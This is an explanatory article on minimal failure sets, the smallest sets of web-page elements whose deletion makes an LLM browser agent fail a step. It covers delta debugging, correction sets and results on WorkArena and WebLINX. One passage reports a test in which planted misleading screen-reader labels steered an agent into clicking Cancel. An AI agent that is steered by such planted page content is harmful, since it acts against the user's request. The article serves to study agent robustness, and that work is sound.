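# Minimal failure sets for web agents: which page elements an agent's action depends on

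## What a web agent reads and what a minimal failure set is

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user, for example to fill in a form, order goods or look something up. It reads a page, chooses whether to click, select from a menu or type text, and then reads the resulting page. It repeats this until it marks the task complete or reaches its step limit.

One way to find out what on a page led an agent to the right button is to delete parts of the page and run the agent again. A minimal failure set is the smallest set of page parts whose deletion turns a successful step into a failed one. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* because they wanted a low-compute way to compare programs that shorten web pages before an agent reads them. Such a set may also help explain the agent's choice, but how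 much it explains depends on what the agent was given to read and what the deletion tested.

### One step of an agent

A step is one observation and one action, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The same research group, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, wrote the agent's choice at step $t$ as

$$\pi(a_t \mid I, o_t, (o_0, a_0), \ldots, (o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}))$$

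Here $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing an action, $a_t$ is the action, $I$ is the prompt containing the task, $o_t$ is the current page, and the remaining pairs are the earlier pages and actions. The model outputs the action as a short string, which ordinary browser-automation software then carries out. For example, `fill('12', 'hello')` types "hello" into the element with identifier 12.

In an example from the documentation of Playwright, one such piece of software, a model has to add "Buy groceries" to a to-do list. Its first observation is a text listing of the page, with a heading that has the reference e3 and a text box that has the reference e5. Its action is to call the typing tool on e5. The next observation is a new listing that contains the added entry with its own checkbox.

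Designers differ on how much history to include. *Read More, Think More* tested agents with anywhere from no earlier pages to the last nine. Other agents get a list of past actions but no past pages. This matters for deletion tests because the current page is only part of the input, and an agent can act on something it saw three steps ago or on a word in the task.

The page can reach the model in three main forms, which are HTML, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. HTML is the markup that the browser receives. It contains elements such as buttons and links, each with a tag, perhaps some text, and attributes like `class` or `value`. The browser turns this markup into a tree of objects, the DOM, and then uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree for screen readers and other assistive technology. According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, each object in this second tree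 has a name, a description, a role (such as button or list) and a state (such as whether a box is checked).

*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows one wiki page in all three forms. In the HTML, a link to the home page is an `a` element with an identifier, a destination address and the text "HomePage". In the accessibility tree, the same link is `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible`, without the destination address.

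The tree is shorter, but it leaves things out, and its usefulness depends on the names that developers supply. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that only 57.27% of the elements that needed a description had one in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone-app sessions. The figure may not hold for web pages, but the mechanism is the same. When an icon has no text or description, the tree contains almost nothing to identify it, even if a person can see plainly what it is.

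People accept this because web pages are long. Much of the evidence on minimal failure sets comes from WorkArena, a benchmark of 33 kinds of office task (such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue) on the business platform ServiceNow. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) report in *WorkArena* that the benchmark's pages contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML (a token is a word or part of one), even after they removed scripts, styles and empty elements.

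The other benchmark is WebLINX, a collection of 2,337 demonstrations of trained people carrying out tasks on 155 real websites. Its pages have 1,775 elements on average (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024). Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, found that some real pages are larger than a megabyte, or roughly a million tokens, while a screenshot takes a few thousand.

Weaker models do better with the shorter accessibility tree, but a stronger model can do better with HTML, even though most of a long page has nothing to do with the task. In *Read More, Think More*, the small open model gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% of WorkArena tasks with the accessibility tree and 27.6% with HTML. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% with the tree and 73.3% with HTML.

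The HTML in that experiment included layout information, such as which element lies on top of which, and stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. The researchers suspect that these models used the layout information. If so, capable agents rely partly on information that a person would not think of as page content.

### The page item and the failure function

To delete parts of a page systematically, one needs a unit. Enomoto and colleagues use a pair: the identifier of an element, and the kind of information within it. Their example is a button with identifier 42:

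`<button value="OK">Submit</button>`

This button yields three page items. (42, @tag) records that it is a button, (42, @text) is its text, "Submit", and (42, value) is its `value` attribute, "OK". Because the items are this small, an experimenter can remove a button's label and leave the button. Defining items this way also ties the results to HTML, so a `class` attribute can belong to a minimal failure set, although an agent that reads the accessibility tree would not normally see it.

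Now take a step $s$ from a trajectory that succeeded, and let $H_s$ be all the page items at that step. For any subset $X$ of $H_s$, delete $X$ from the page at that step and let the agent act. The failure function $f(X)$ is 1 if the deletion makes the task fail, and 0 if it does not. Any $X$ with $f(X) = 1$ is a failure set, and the minimal failure set is the smallest of them:

$$X^* = \arg\min_{X \subseteq H_s,\ f(X)=1} |X|$$

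A page can contain thousands of items, too many to test every subset, so Enomoto and colleagues approximate $X^*$ with a search algorithm from software testing.

The function $f$ records whether the agent fails, not whether its actions change. On WorkArena, failure means that the whole task comes out wrong. Suppose a deletion sends the agent to the wrong menu, but it notices, goes back and finishes the task. Then $f(X) = 0$, even though the deletion changed what the agent did.

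WebLINX has no live website on which the agent could continue, so failure there means scoring below 0.5 on a single action. For a click, the score compares the area of the chosen element with the area of the element the human demonstrator clicked. A reasonable click on a different element can therefore count as a failure.

The other feature is the word "smallest". Several sets can tie for smallest, and the formula does not say which of them to report.

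### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose an agent has the task "Save the invoice", and the page has a heading (element 3) and two buttons (elements 7 and 8). The correct action is to click element 7. To keep the example small, the tags stay in place and only these six items can go:

| Page item | Content |
|---|---|
| (3, @text) | "Invoice 118" |
| (7, @text) | "Save" |
| (7, aria-label) | "Save invoice", a name for screen readers |
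| (7, class) | "btn-blue", which sets the colour |
| (8, @text) | "Cancel" |
| (8, title) | "Save your work before you leave", a tooltip |

Suppose an agent clicks element 7 if either the button's text or its screen-reader name mentions saving. If neither does, the agent looks for the word "save" elsewhere, finds it in the tooltip on element 8, the Cancel button, clicks that instead, and loses the invoice.

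Deleting the text "Save" from element 7 doesn't change the agent's action, because the screen-reader name is still there. Deleting only the screen-reader name doesn't change it either. If both are deleted, the agent clicks Cancel instead of taking the correct step, so the minimal failure set is {(7, @text), (7, aria-label)}.

A sufficient set is a smallest set of items that still yields the same action when everything else is removed. Here (7, @text) is sufficient alone, and so is (7, aria-label). This example has two sufficient sets of one item each, and one minimal failure set, which contains both items.

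A cautious agent, by contrast, clicks element 7 only if the text and the screen-reader name agree. Deleting either item breaks the step, so there are two minimal failure sets of one item each, and the formula returns only one of them. The only sufficient set contains both items. A minimal failure set with one item therefore means that losing that item was enough to break the step, not that the agent needed only that item.

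A correction set is a smallest set of items whose removal stops a wrong action. To illustrate this, we need an agent that goes wrong with all six items in place. Suppose a third agent gives great weight to tooltips, so it reads "Save your work before you leave" and clicks Cancel. This step has no minimal failure set, because the agent was already failing before anything was removed. The correction set here is {(8, title)}, which is the tooltip. Without it, the agent might click Save or might just scroll down. Either outcome meets the definition, which requires only that the wrong click stop.

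Research on explaining simpler classifiers makes a similar distinction. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) distinguishes abductive explanations, which explain why a classifier gave its output, from contrastive ones, which explain why it didn't give another. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that determines the output, much like a sufficient set. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the output when the others stay the same.

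Each contrastive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one member of every abductive explanation, and vice versa. On the invoice page, for example, the easygoing agent has two ways to reach the right button, so a deletion has to block both.

The link is only a guide for real web agents, because the theorem applies to a classifier that gives one fixed output for each input and whose features can take any value. A language model can answer differently on two identical runs, deletion is only one way to change a page, and $f$ tracks whether the task fails rather than whether the action changes.

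### Two readings of "why did the agent act wrongly?"

Enomoto and colleagues built all their minimal failure sets from steps the agent got right, and produced the wrong actions by deleting items from the page. These sets therefore help explain why the agent went wrong once those items were missing. Explaining why an agent went wrong on the page as it stood calls for something like a correction set.

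After the deletion, the easygoing agent clicks Cancel because of the tooltip on element 8. The tooltip is still not in the minimal failure set, because the set includes only the elements that had kept the agent on the correct action.

Errors on intact pages are fairly common. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which the web consultancy MERJ gave two buttons misleading screen-reader labels. When asked to save a document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. The test is a clean example of an error on an intact page, though MERJ has an interest in this kind of finding and the result concerns one agent at one time. The labels are the obvious candidate for a correction set because the testers planted them, whereas on an ordinary page nobody knows in advance which elements to check.

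*CausalFlow* (2026) also starts from failed runs, but it works on whole steps. It changes individual steps, re-executes everything downstream, and looks for a minimal repair that makes the run succeed. This can identify which decision caused the failure, but not which part of the page led to that decision.

The right set to use depends on the purpose. A minimal failure set suits a developer whose page-shortening program has started to break an agent, because the developer's question is about missing items. A site owner could also use one as a list of things to leave alone in a redesign. But if the agent already fails on the live page, the owner needs to know what to change, and can't learn that from sets built from successful steps.

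Deletion provides weaker evidence for its most ambitious use, explaining the model's reasoning. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that name page elements that do not exist. To compare the model's internal activity, the researchers needed pairs of nearly identical inputs, one leading to a valid action and the other to an invented element. They tried to make these pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list of available ones, but only 38% of the removals led to an invented element.

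## How the reduction algorithm works and what its result proves

Enomoto and colleagues used ddmin, a search algorithm from *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* by Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), which introduced an automatic way to shorten bug reports. When a long input crashes a program, most of that input usually has nothing to do with the crash. In Hildebrandt and Zeller's approach, which they called delta debugging, a computer deletes parts of the input, runs the program again, and keeps each deletion if the program still crashes.

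One of their examples was an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an expanded version of the same paper, reports that 57 tests reduced the page to a single line, the HTML that begins a drop-down menu. A second run deleted characters instead of lines and reduced that line to `<SELECT>`, the bare tag for such a menu. The original page had several of these menus, and the search returned one.

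The ddmin algorithm shortens a list of changes. In the Mozilla case, each change adds some text to an empty page, so the result is the text left on the page, `<SELECT>`, and every character of it is needed for the crash. Enomoto and colleagues use the same algorithm but start from a full page and delete an item with each change, so the result is a minimal failure set, the items that must all be missing for the agent to fail.

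Zeller also searched for things that prevent a failure. One program crashed the compiler GCC, but the crash went away when he switched on 31 optimization options together. He traced this to one option in seven tests. He then took that option off the list, searched again, and after seven more tests found another that prevented the crash. The remaining 29 did not prevent it.

His first search did not reveal that the second option existed. A search for a minimal failure set likewise doesn't reveal whether other such sets exist. Enomoto and colleagues note that ddmin returns one set "among potentially many".

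### The steps of ddmin

The search starts with a candidate set $C$, a short list of page items whose joint deletion makes the agent fail. It then works as follows, with $n = 2$ at the start:

1. Split $C$ into $n$ chunks of roughly equal size.
2. Put one chunk back on the page, delete the rest of $C$, and run the agent. If it still fails, that chunk didn't need to be missing. Drop it from $C$ for good, lower $n$ by one (but not below 2), and return to step 1. If the agent succeeds, try the next chunk.
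3. If no chunk could go back, double $n$, up to the number of items in $C$, and return to step 1. If every chunk was already a single item, stop.

The original algorithm also tests deleting each chunk on its own, with the rest of $C$ left on the page. The version Enomoto and colleagues describe omits those tests.

The invoice page from the previous section has six items, which we can number in any order. Item 2 is the text "Save", and item 5 is the screen-reader name of the same button. The easygoing agent needs at least one of them, so we assume that it fails whenever both are missing, whatever else is missing.

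| Test | Items deleted | Agent | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | succeeds | tries the other half |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | succeeds | splits into {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6} |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | succeeds | tries the next chunk |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | fails | puts 3 and 4 back for good |
| 5 | 5, 6 | succeeds | tries the next chunk |
| 6 | 1, 2, 6 | succeeds | tries the next chunk |
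| 7 | 1, 2, 5 | fails | puts 6 back for good |
| 8 | 5 | succeeds | tries the next chunk |
| 9 | 1, 2 | succeeds | splits into single items |
| 10 | 2, 5 | fails | puts 1 back for good |
| 11 | 5 | succeeds | tries the next item |
| 12 | 2 | succeeds | stops with {2, 5} |

This takes 12 tests, whereas testing every subset of the six items would take 64. Test 11 repeats test 8, so a program that stores earlier outcomes could skip it. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes storing outcomes this way as normal practice.

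The number of tests depends on how the failure is spread over the items. If a single item causes the failure, and every set that contains it also causes the failure, Zeller's version needs at most $2\log_2|C|$ tests. In the worst case it needs $|C|^2 + 3|C|$. For 20 items, that is fewer than nine tests at best and 460 at worst, while testing every subset would take more than a million.

The advantage of ddmin over trying every subset is smaller for short lists. The candidate sets of Enomoto and colleagues have six or seven items on average, and seven items have 128 subsets. In simulations with fixed answers, ddmin needed six to nine tests on average, depending partly on whether the chunks grouped items close together on the page. Trying every subset would have taken more than ten times as many tests, but it would have found the smallest set among the candidates.

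Zeller's paper also contains a faster algorithm, dd, which narrows the difference between an input that works and one that fails. On the drop-down line, dd needed seven tests and ddmin needed 26. But ddmin is more useful for explaining an agent's choice. On the invoice page, dd could stop after finding that deleting item 2 makes the agent fail when items 4, 5 and 6 are already gone. That finding doesn't show that item 5 is relevant and items 4 and 6 aren't.

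### The smallest set and a 1-minimal set

The definition of a minimal failure set asks for the smallest set, but ddmin guarantees something weaker. Its result $X$ is 1-minimal, which means that the agent fails with $X$ deleted and succeeds if any single member goes back on the page:

$$f(X) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad f(X \setminus \{x\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

A 1-minimal set can be larger than necessary because an early test can rule out a smaller set. Suppose that deleting item 1 alone breaks a step, and so does deleting items 4 and 5 together. The first test deletes items 4, 5 and 6, and the agent fails, so the search puts items 1, 2 and 3 back for good. It ends with {4, 5}, although {1} is smaller.

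Sometimes a set of deletions that breaks a step can be reduced only by restoring two items together. Suppose a button has the text "Save", the tooltip "Save invoice" and the screen-reader name "Submit". The agent follows the text when there is one. Otherwise it relies on the other two names, and it doesn't click if they disagree. Deleting all three breaks the step, but restoring any one of them lets the agent click correctly. Restoring the tooltip and screen-reader name together leaves only the text deleted, and the step still fails because those two names disagree.

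The set of all three is 1-minimal, even though it contains a failure set of one item. If the first split is {text, tooltip} and {screen-reader name}, the version of ddmin in the table never deletes the text alone, so it returns all three. Zeller's version would find the smaller set, because it also tests each chunk by itself.

With long inputs, the result can be far larger than the smallest input that still fails. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, ran byte-by-byte delta debugging on a C program of about 95 kilobytes that crashed GCC. After 232,803 tests, it stopped at 45,061 bytes, none of which it could remove alone. Their own method uses the tests to infer which parts belong together, such as an opening and a closing bracket, and removes them as a pair. It reduced the same program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

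A list of six or seven page items leaves much less room for this. Still, when a published minimal failure set has several members, it's safer to call it *a* 1-minimal set than *the* smallest one.

### How to read a result

If the result has one item, that item was individually necessary, given everything else on the page and in the agent's history.

The set {2, 5} means that the agent needed at least one of the text and the screen-reader name, but not both. The last two tests in the table show this: the agent succeeds with the screen-reader name deleted and the text in place, and also with the text deleted and the screen-reader name in place.

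The same holds for any 1-minimal set $X$. Its members are substitutes for one another because, by definition, $f(X \setminus \{x\}) = 0$ for every $x$ in $X$, which means the agent doesn't fail if $x$ stays on the page and all the other members are removed.

The cautious agent needs both item 2 and item 5, but ddmin would return only {5} on the numbered page. Its first test deletes items 4, 5 and 6, the agent fails, and ddmin restores item 2 for all later tests. The result therefore lists only one of two items when an agent needs both, and lists both when the agent can use either.

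Enomoto and colleagues built the sets to compute coverage, a score that credits a page-shortening method for a step only if the method keeps every item in the set. But the removal tests show that any one item is enough when the rest of the page is intact. Shortening also removes much of the rest of the page, so requiring every item may be a sensible margin of safety, but the tests don't show that this is necessary.

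The result also depends on which items are on the candidate list. If the list includes the text "Save" but omits the screen-reader name, deleting every item on the list leaves that name on the page. The agent then succeeds, so the search never starts. An incomplete list can therefore cause the algorithm to miss a failure set, but it can't cause it to report a harmless deletion as harmful.

On WorkArena, the search uses a test that takes less compute and counts a failure only if the agent repeats one particular wrong action. An item that "rescues" the agent there may therefore only have led it to a different mistake.

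### Three assumptions about the tests

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists three assumptions behind delta debugging, all of which real pages can violate.

Monotonicity means that if deleting a set causes failure, deleting any larger set that contains it does too. This can fail to hold on a form with a box labelled "Postcode" next to one labelled "Billing postcode". If only the "Postcode" label is deleted, an agent might type the delivery postcode into the billing box. If both labels are deleted, it might fill in the first box and happen to be right. When the candidate list contains both labels, the agent then succeeds in the opening test and the search never starts, even though deleting the "Postcode" label alone would have made the agent fail.

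Unambiguity means that a failure has one source, so if two sets each cause the failure, the items they share cause it too. The cautious agent breaks this assumption because its two failure sets share no items. Many ordinary steps probably break it as well, because an agent often needs both a field and the value to put into it.

Consistency means that every test gives a clear yes or no. Deleting a tag can break this by leaving markup that the test software can't load, so the agent never acts. Zeller's version has a third outcome, "unresolved", for such cases.

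If all three assumptions hold, a 1-minimal set is the smallest failure set. Suppose a 1-minimal set $X$ contained a smaller failure set. Some item of $X$ would lie outside that smaller set, and by monotonicity the agent would still fail if only that item were put back on the page. This contradicts 1-minimality, so $X$ contains no smaller failure set. Now let $Y$ be a smallest failure set. By unambiguity, $X \cap Y$ is also a failure set, and since it lies inside $X$, it must equal $X$. So $Y$ contains $X$, and since $Y$ is no larger than $X$, the two are equal.

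Without unambiguity, the result can still be one of several correct answers, as with the cautious agent, but without monotonicity it can be misleading. Zeller's example is a program that fails on any unclosed HTML tag. The input `<A></A><B>` fails because of `<B>`, but the search may reduce it to `<A>`, which also fails but isn't what was wrong with the original input.

A stricter test can keep the search on one failure, but it may produce a larger set. The shortest input that crashed FLEX, a text-processing tool, had 2,121 characters when Zeller counted any crash as a failure, and 6,749 when he counted only crashes at the same place in the program as the original crash. Requiring an agent to repeat the same wrong action is a similar restriction.

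Reading the members as substitutes doesn't depend on monotonicity, because the tests show directly that the agent succeeds when any one member is left on the page and the others are removed. Monotonicity adds that the agent also succeeds when two or more are left, but the button with three names shows that this can be false.

Tao and Xue treat monotonicity as a matter of degree. Their program counts how often past tests were consistent with monotonicity, and the better the record, the more readily it skips tests whose outcome monotonicity would predict. Compared with an existing tool, CHISEL, this cut processing time by 59.2% and made the results 6.7% smaller. This speeds up work on large programs, but a list of seven page items offers few tests to skip. Kumbhakern and Gopinath's pairing idea seems more useful for web pages, since it amounts to testing whether two items can go back together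 when neither can go back alone.

### Agents that answer differently each time

Language models vary from run to run, a problem that the original work on crashing programs mostly avoided. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Nine of the 12 tests in the table should end in success, and if the runs are independent, the chance that all nine do is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. If test 1 fails by chance, the search puts items 1, 2 and 3 back permanently. If every later test comes out as it should, the search ends with {4, 5, 6}, a set that doesn't break the agent. Rerunning the final set would reveal the error.

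Before the search begins, Enomoto and colleagues guard against chance failures by requiring the full candidate set to cause failure in two independent runs. If one run in ten failed by chance, both would do so only once in a hundred times. They acknowledge that the tests during the search are not deterministic either. Storing old outcomes therefore has a drawback, because rerunning a repeated test, such as test 11, would provide a second check on its result.

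*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a method for shortening a failing input that doesn't fail on every run, using lifts, a small rover and a robot arm. The arm is the closest to a web agent, because a model chooses its movements partly at random. The method first runs the failing input many times, groups the failures by type and, by default, targets the most common type. It then runs each shortened input several times and accepts it only if that type of failure still occurs often enough and with similar measurements.

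Repeating every test makes the search slow, so Valle and colleagues' faster versions try reductions provisionally, save intermediate results, and run the full set of repeats only when necessary. If a reduction fails this check, the program returns to an earlier result. Valle and colleagues don't claim that the final result is 1-minimal. That seems right, because when outcomes are random, "removing any item stops the failure" is a claim about failure rates and needs a threshold.

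They also found that the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. I expect this to happen less on web pages, though nobody in this literature seems to have checked. Shortening a lift's schedule removes events that could add randomness, whereas shortening a list of deletions puts content back on the page.

### When several cues each lead to the same click

An agent can also make a wrong click on a page with nothing missing. Suppose a shopper asks for standard delivery, but the agent chooses express. Suppose also that a banner recommending express delivery is enough to produce this choice, and that a label reading "Preferred option" and a default value of "Express" are enough together but not separately. The wrong click then has two sufficient sets, {banner} and {label, default value}.

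A tester looking for the cause might remove one item at a time. If the tester removes the banner, the agent still chooses express because of the label and the default value. The agent still follows the banner if only the label or only the default value is removed. No single removal stops the wrong click, so the tester might conclude that none of the three items matters.

A removal can stop the failure only if it takes at least one item out of every sufficient set. The two minimal removals that do this here, {banner, label} and {banner, default value}, are the correction sets. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with each set in a collection a hitting set. A hitting set is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer a hitting set.

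The general rule follows from monotonicity. Let $H$ be the items on the page and $R$ the items removed. Adding items to a page that already produces the wrong click never stops it, so the agent still makes that click exactly when $H \setminus R$ contains a whole sufficient set. The click therefore stops exactly when

$$R \cap K \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every sufficient set } K$$

The correction sets are the sets $R$ that meet this condition and are minimal, meaning that no member can be left out. The rule needs all of them, including those larger than the smallest one.

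Taking minimal hitting sets also works in reverse. The minimal sets that hit both {banner, label} and {banner, default value} are {banner} and {label, default value}, the sufficient sets we started with. The same operation applies to steps that go right, where the minimal failure sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sets of elements that suffice for success.

The same theorem links abductive and contrastive explanations of classifiers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Reiter and adds that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example that matches our cautious agent, with one abductive explanation, {2, 3}, and two contrastive ones, {2} and {3}.

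In principle, an experimenter could collect all the correction sets and calculate the sufficient sets from them. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but that modern solvers manage it in practice. It also reports that finding the smallest explanation this way is often quicker than searching for it directly.

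Collecting all the sets is the harder part for web agents, because one run of ddmin gives only one. On the delivery page, it might return {banner, label}, and a reader would not learn about the default value.

Monotonicity is also doubtful for large models. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "ladybug". A small patch of its pixels, with everything else masked, gets the same label. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the label to a young newt, even though the full photograph is labeled "ladybug". If a language model reads pages in a similar way, the hitting-set rule is a good guide to what to test next, but experimenters can't treat a set calculated from it as a finding until they have run the agent on that page.

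### But-for causes and overdetermination

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the but-for test used in law, under which an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Under this test, the item in a one-item minimal failure set is a cause of the agent's success, and the item in a one-item correction set is a cause of the agent's error.

The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the standard example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so the test counts neither as a cause.

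An item is a but-for cause, meaning that removing it alone would prevent the outcome, exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. This is the hitting-set rule applied to a single item. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports a common definition of overdetermination as two or more distinct sets of causes that are each sufficient, and adds that no member of such a set is a but-for cause. That addition is too strong if the sets overlap. If {banner, label} and {banner, default value} were the sufficient sets, removing the banner alone would stop the wrong click.

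Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that handles the forest fire. Their earlier definitions allow one to ask what would have happened under different circumstances. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The match counts as a cause by the same reasoning. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) instead counts the lightning and the match together as one cause, and each of them as part of that cause.

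*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the modified definition to both versions of the fire. When either event is enough to start the fire, the two events form one joint cause, and each has half the responsibility. When both are needed, each is a separate but-for cause. The easygoing and cautious agents show the same pattern.

The match is close enough to state exactly. Under the modified definition, a set of facts $X$ is a cause of an outcome if:

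- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- changing $X$, while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have changed the outcome;
- no smaller part of $X$ would have done the same.

A deletion test changes the items in $X$ and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. A minimal failure set that contains no smaller failure set is therefore a cause of the agent's success in this sense. ddmin tests only the subsets with one item missing, so ruling out the other subsets requires monotonicity.

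I think the modified definition is better for reading these sets because it distinguishes cases where either element would be enough from cases where both were needed, which matters to anyone about to change a page. The earlier definitions would call the text "Save" and the screen-reader name causes in both cases.

Neither version determines which of two substitutes the agent actually used. In another well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle, but a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* points out that such a model has the same structure as the fire with two sufficient causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle solves the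 problem.

An agent that reads the text "Save" and clicks at once, using the screen-reader name only as a fallback, gives the same results in all 12 tests as an agent that weighs the text and the name equally. Telling them apart would require measuring what happened between reading the page and choosing the click.

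## Removal experiments on web tasks

Enomoto and colleagues released the study that introduced minimal failure sets in May 2026 and revised it in November. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 on one task from each of WorkArena's 33 task types and on 300 examples from WebLINX. They then took steps that the models had gotten right and looked for page elements whose deletion made the models get those steps wrong.

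At every step, the agent also had to list the page items relevant to its action. A program saved this list with the page's HTML and the action. The researchers deleted only items on the list, so an item that the agent used but didn't list could not be in a minimal failure set.

### Replaying a step and deleting from it

To test a WorkArena step, a program opens a fresh browser session and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to that step. It then compares the new page with the saved one to check that the replay worked.

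The comparison can't be exact, because ServiceNow pages contain timestamps, session codes and the user's name. Enomoto and colleagues use about 90 rules to ignore such differences. The coding agent Claude Code suggested rules, and the researchers checked each one.

Most of the rules cover things like loading spinners and notification sounds, but one ignores the rows of list tables, which depend on the database's contents at the time. Two pages can therefore count as the same while listing different records, and an agent that reads those records might act differently even if nothing was deleted.

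Once the pages match, the program deletes every listed item on the page and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. If the agent fails the task in two independent runs, the deleted items become the candidate set, and ddmin shrinks it. WebLINX needs no replay, because each example is a saved page with one action to predict.

| Stage | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 99 | 900 |
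| Successful attempts | 63 | 329 |
| Steps tested | 321 | 129 |
| Steps that failed twice after the deletion | 81 | 44 |
| Minimal failure sets | 59 | 42 |
| Mean size of the candidate set | 6.8 items | 6.3 items |
| Mean size of the minimal failure set | 1.93 items | 1.50 items |
| Sets with one item | 80% | 71% |

In 240 of the 321 WorkArena steps, the agent finished the task at least once in two tries even with every item it had listed removed. This may be partly because it could recover on later pages. But WebLINX has no later pages, and the agent also succeeded without the listed items in 85 of its 129 steps. In those cases, the rest of the page, the task or the history must have given the agent enough information.

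The published sets therefore describe only 18% of the tested steps on WorkArena and 33% on WebLINX, the ones where the agent depended most on what it had listed. The average of 1.93 items covers only those steps and can't be applied to a typical action, because the procedure found no set for most steps.

The average also combines two very different groups. On WorkArena, 47 of the 59 sets (80%) contain one item, and the other 12 contain 67 items in total, an average of between five and six each. On WebLINX, 30 sets contain one item, and the other 12 average just under three.

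Enomoto and colleagues don't explain two of the drops in the table. They count 59 "valid" sets from 81 WorkArena steps without defining "valid", and they don't say how 329 successful WebLINX attempts became 129 tested steps. WorkArena lost 27% of its steps at the last stage, compared with 5% on WebLINX, possibly because the two benchmarks use different tests at that stage.

### Which kinds of item the sets contain

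Enomoto and colleagues also checked which kinds of page item matter. They deleted one kind at a time from every page, such as all the text or all the `value` attributes, and counted the sets that lost a member. The table gives the share of sets affected, with the five most common tags and attributes on each benchmark.

| Kind of item | WorkArena (59 sets) | WebLINX (42 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.5% | 59.5% |
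| Tags | `select` 13.6%, `span` 8.5%, `a` 6.8%, `td` 5.1%, `input` 5.1% | `a` 7.1%, `button` 4.8%, `div` 4.8%, `input` 2.4%, `h2` 2.4% |
| Attributes | `value` 22.0%, `id` 16.9%, `class` 10.2%, `selected` 5.1%, `onclick` 3.4% | `href` 16.7%, `value` 7.1%, `class` 7.1%, `aria-label` 7.1%, `data-testid` 4.8% |

A `select` tag marks a drop-down menu, an `a` tag marks a link, and `href` is the link's destination. The percentages overlap because one set can contain several kinds of item.

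On WorkArena, only 18 of the 59 sets contain any text. In the other 41, the agent failed although all the text between the tags was still on the page. Much of WorkArena consists of forms, menus and lists, where `value` can hold a field's content and `selected` marks the current choice in a menu. An agent can read the form's state from those attributes, but not from a label such as "Priority".

The percentages are based on few sets. On WebLINX, 2.4% is one set, and on WorkArena, 3.4% is two, so the order of the tags could easily change with another sample. The difference in text is much larger, with 25 of 42 sets on WebLINX and 18 of 59 on WorkArena. This is consistent with a separate result, in which a search method that matches words did about as well as one that compares meanings on WebLINX, but worse on WorkArena.

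*Read More, Think More*, by Enomoto and colleagues, compared HTML with the accessibility tree, which was in effect a much coarser removal experiment. Switching from HTML to the tree reduced the share of WorkArena tasks completed from 67.0% to 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 56.7% to 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The drop was even larger for GPT-5.1. Most of Claude's drop came from tasks that involve filtering a list.

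So something in the HTML that the tree leaves out helps these models on this benchmark, which is consistent with `class` appearing in the minimal failure sets. But the swap changes thousands of items at once, so we can't tell from it which of them helped.

### A test for one particular wrong action

On WorkArena, a full test of each reduced deletion would mean running the agent through several live pages to the end of the task. Enomoto and colleagues avoid this with a proxy oracle, a shorter test that replaces the full one. They record the wrong action the agent took when all the candidates were missing. In each later test, they show the agent the edited page once and count a failure only if it repeats that action. Even so, building the WorkArena sets took 2,729 model calls, with an average input of 68,000 tokens.

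Because the test checks only whether the agent repeats the same wrong click, the set can include deletions that aren't needed to make the task fail. Suppose an agent has to click "Submit order", but clicks "Save draft" when all the candidates are deleted. The search puts one label back, and the agent clicks "Delete order". The task would still fail, but the test counts this as a success because the agent didn't click "Save draft". The search therefore keeps the label in the set, as if the failure depended on deleting it.

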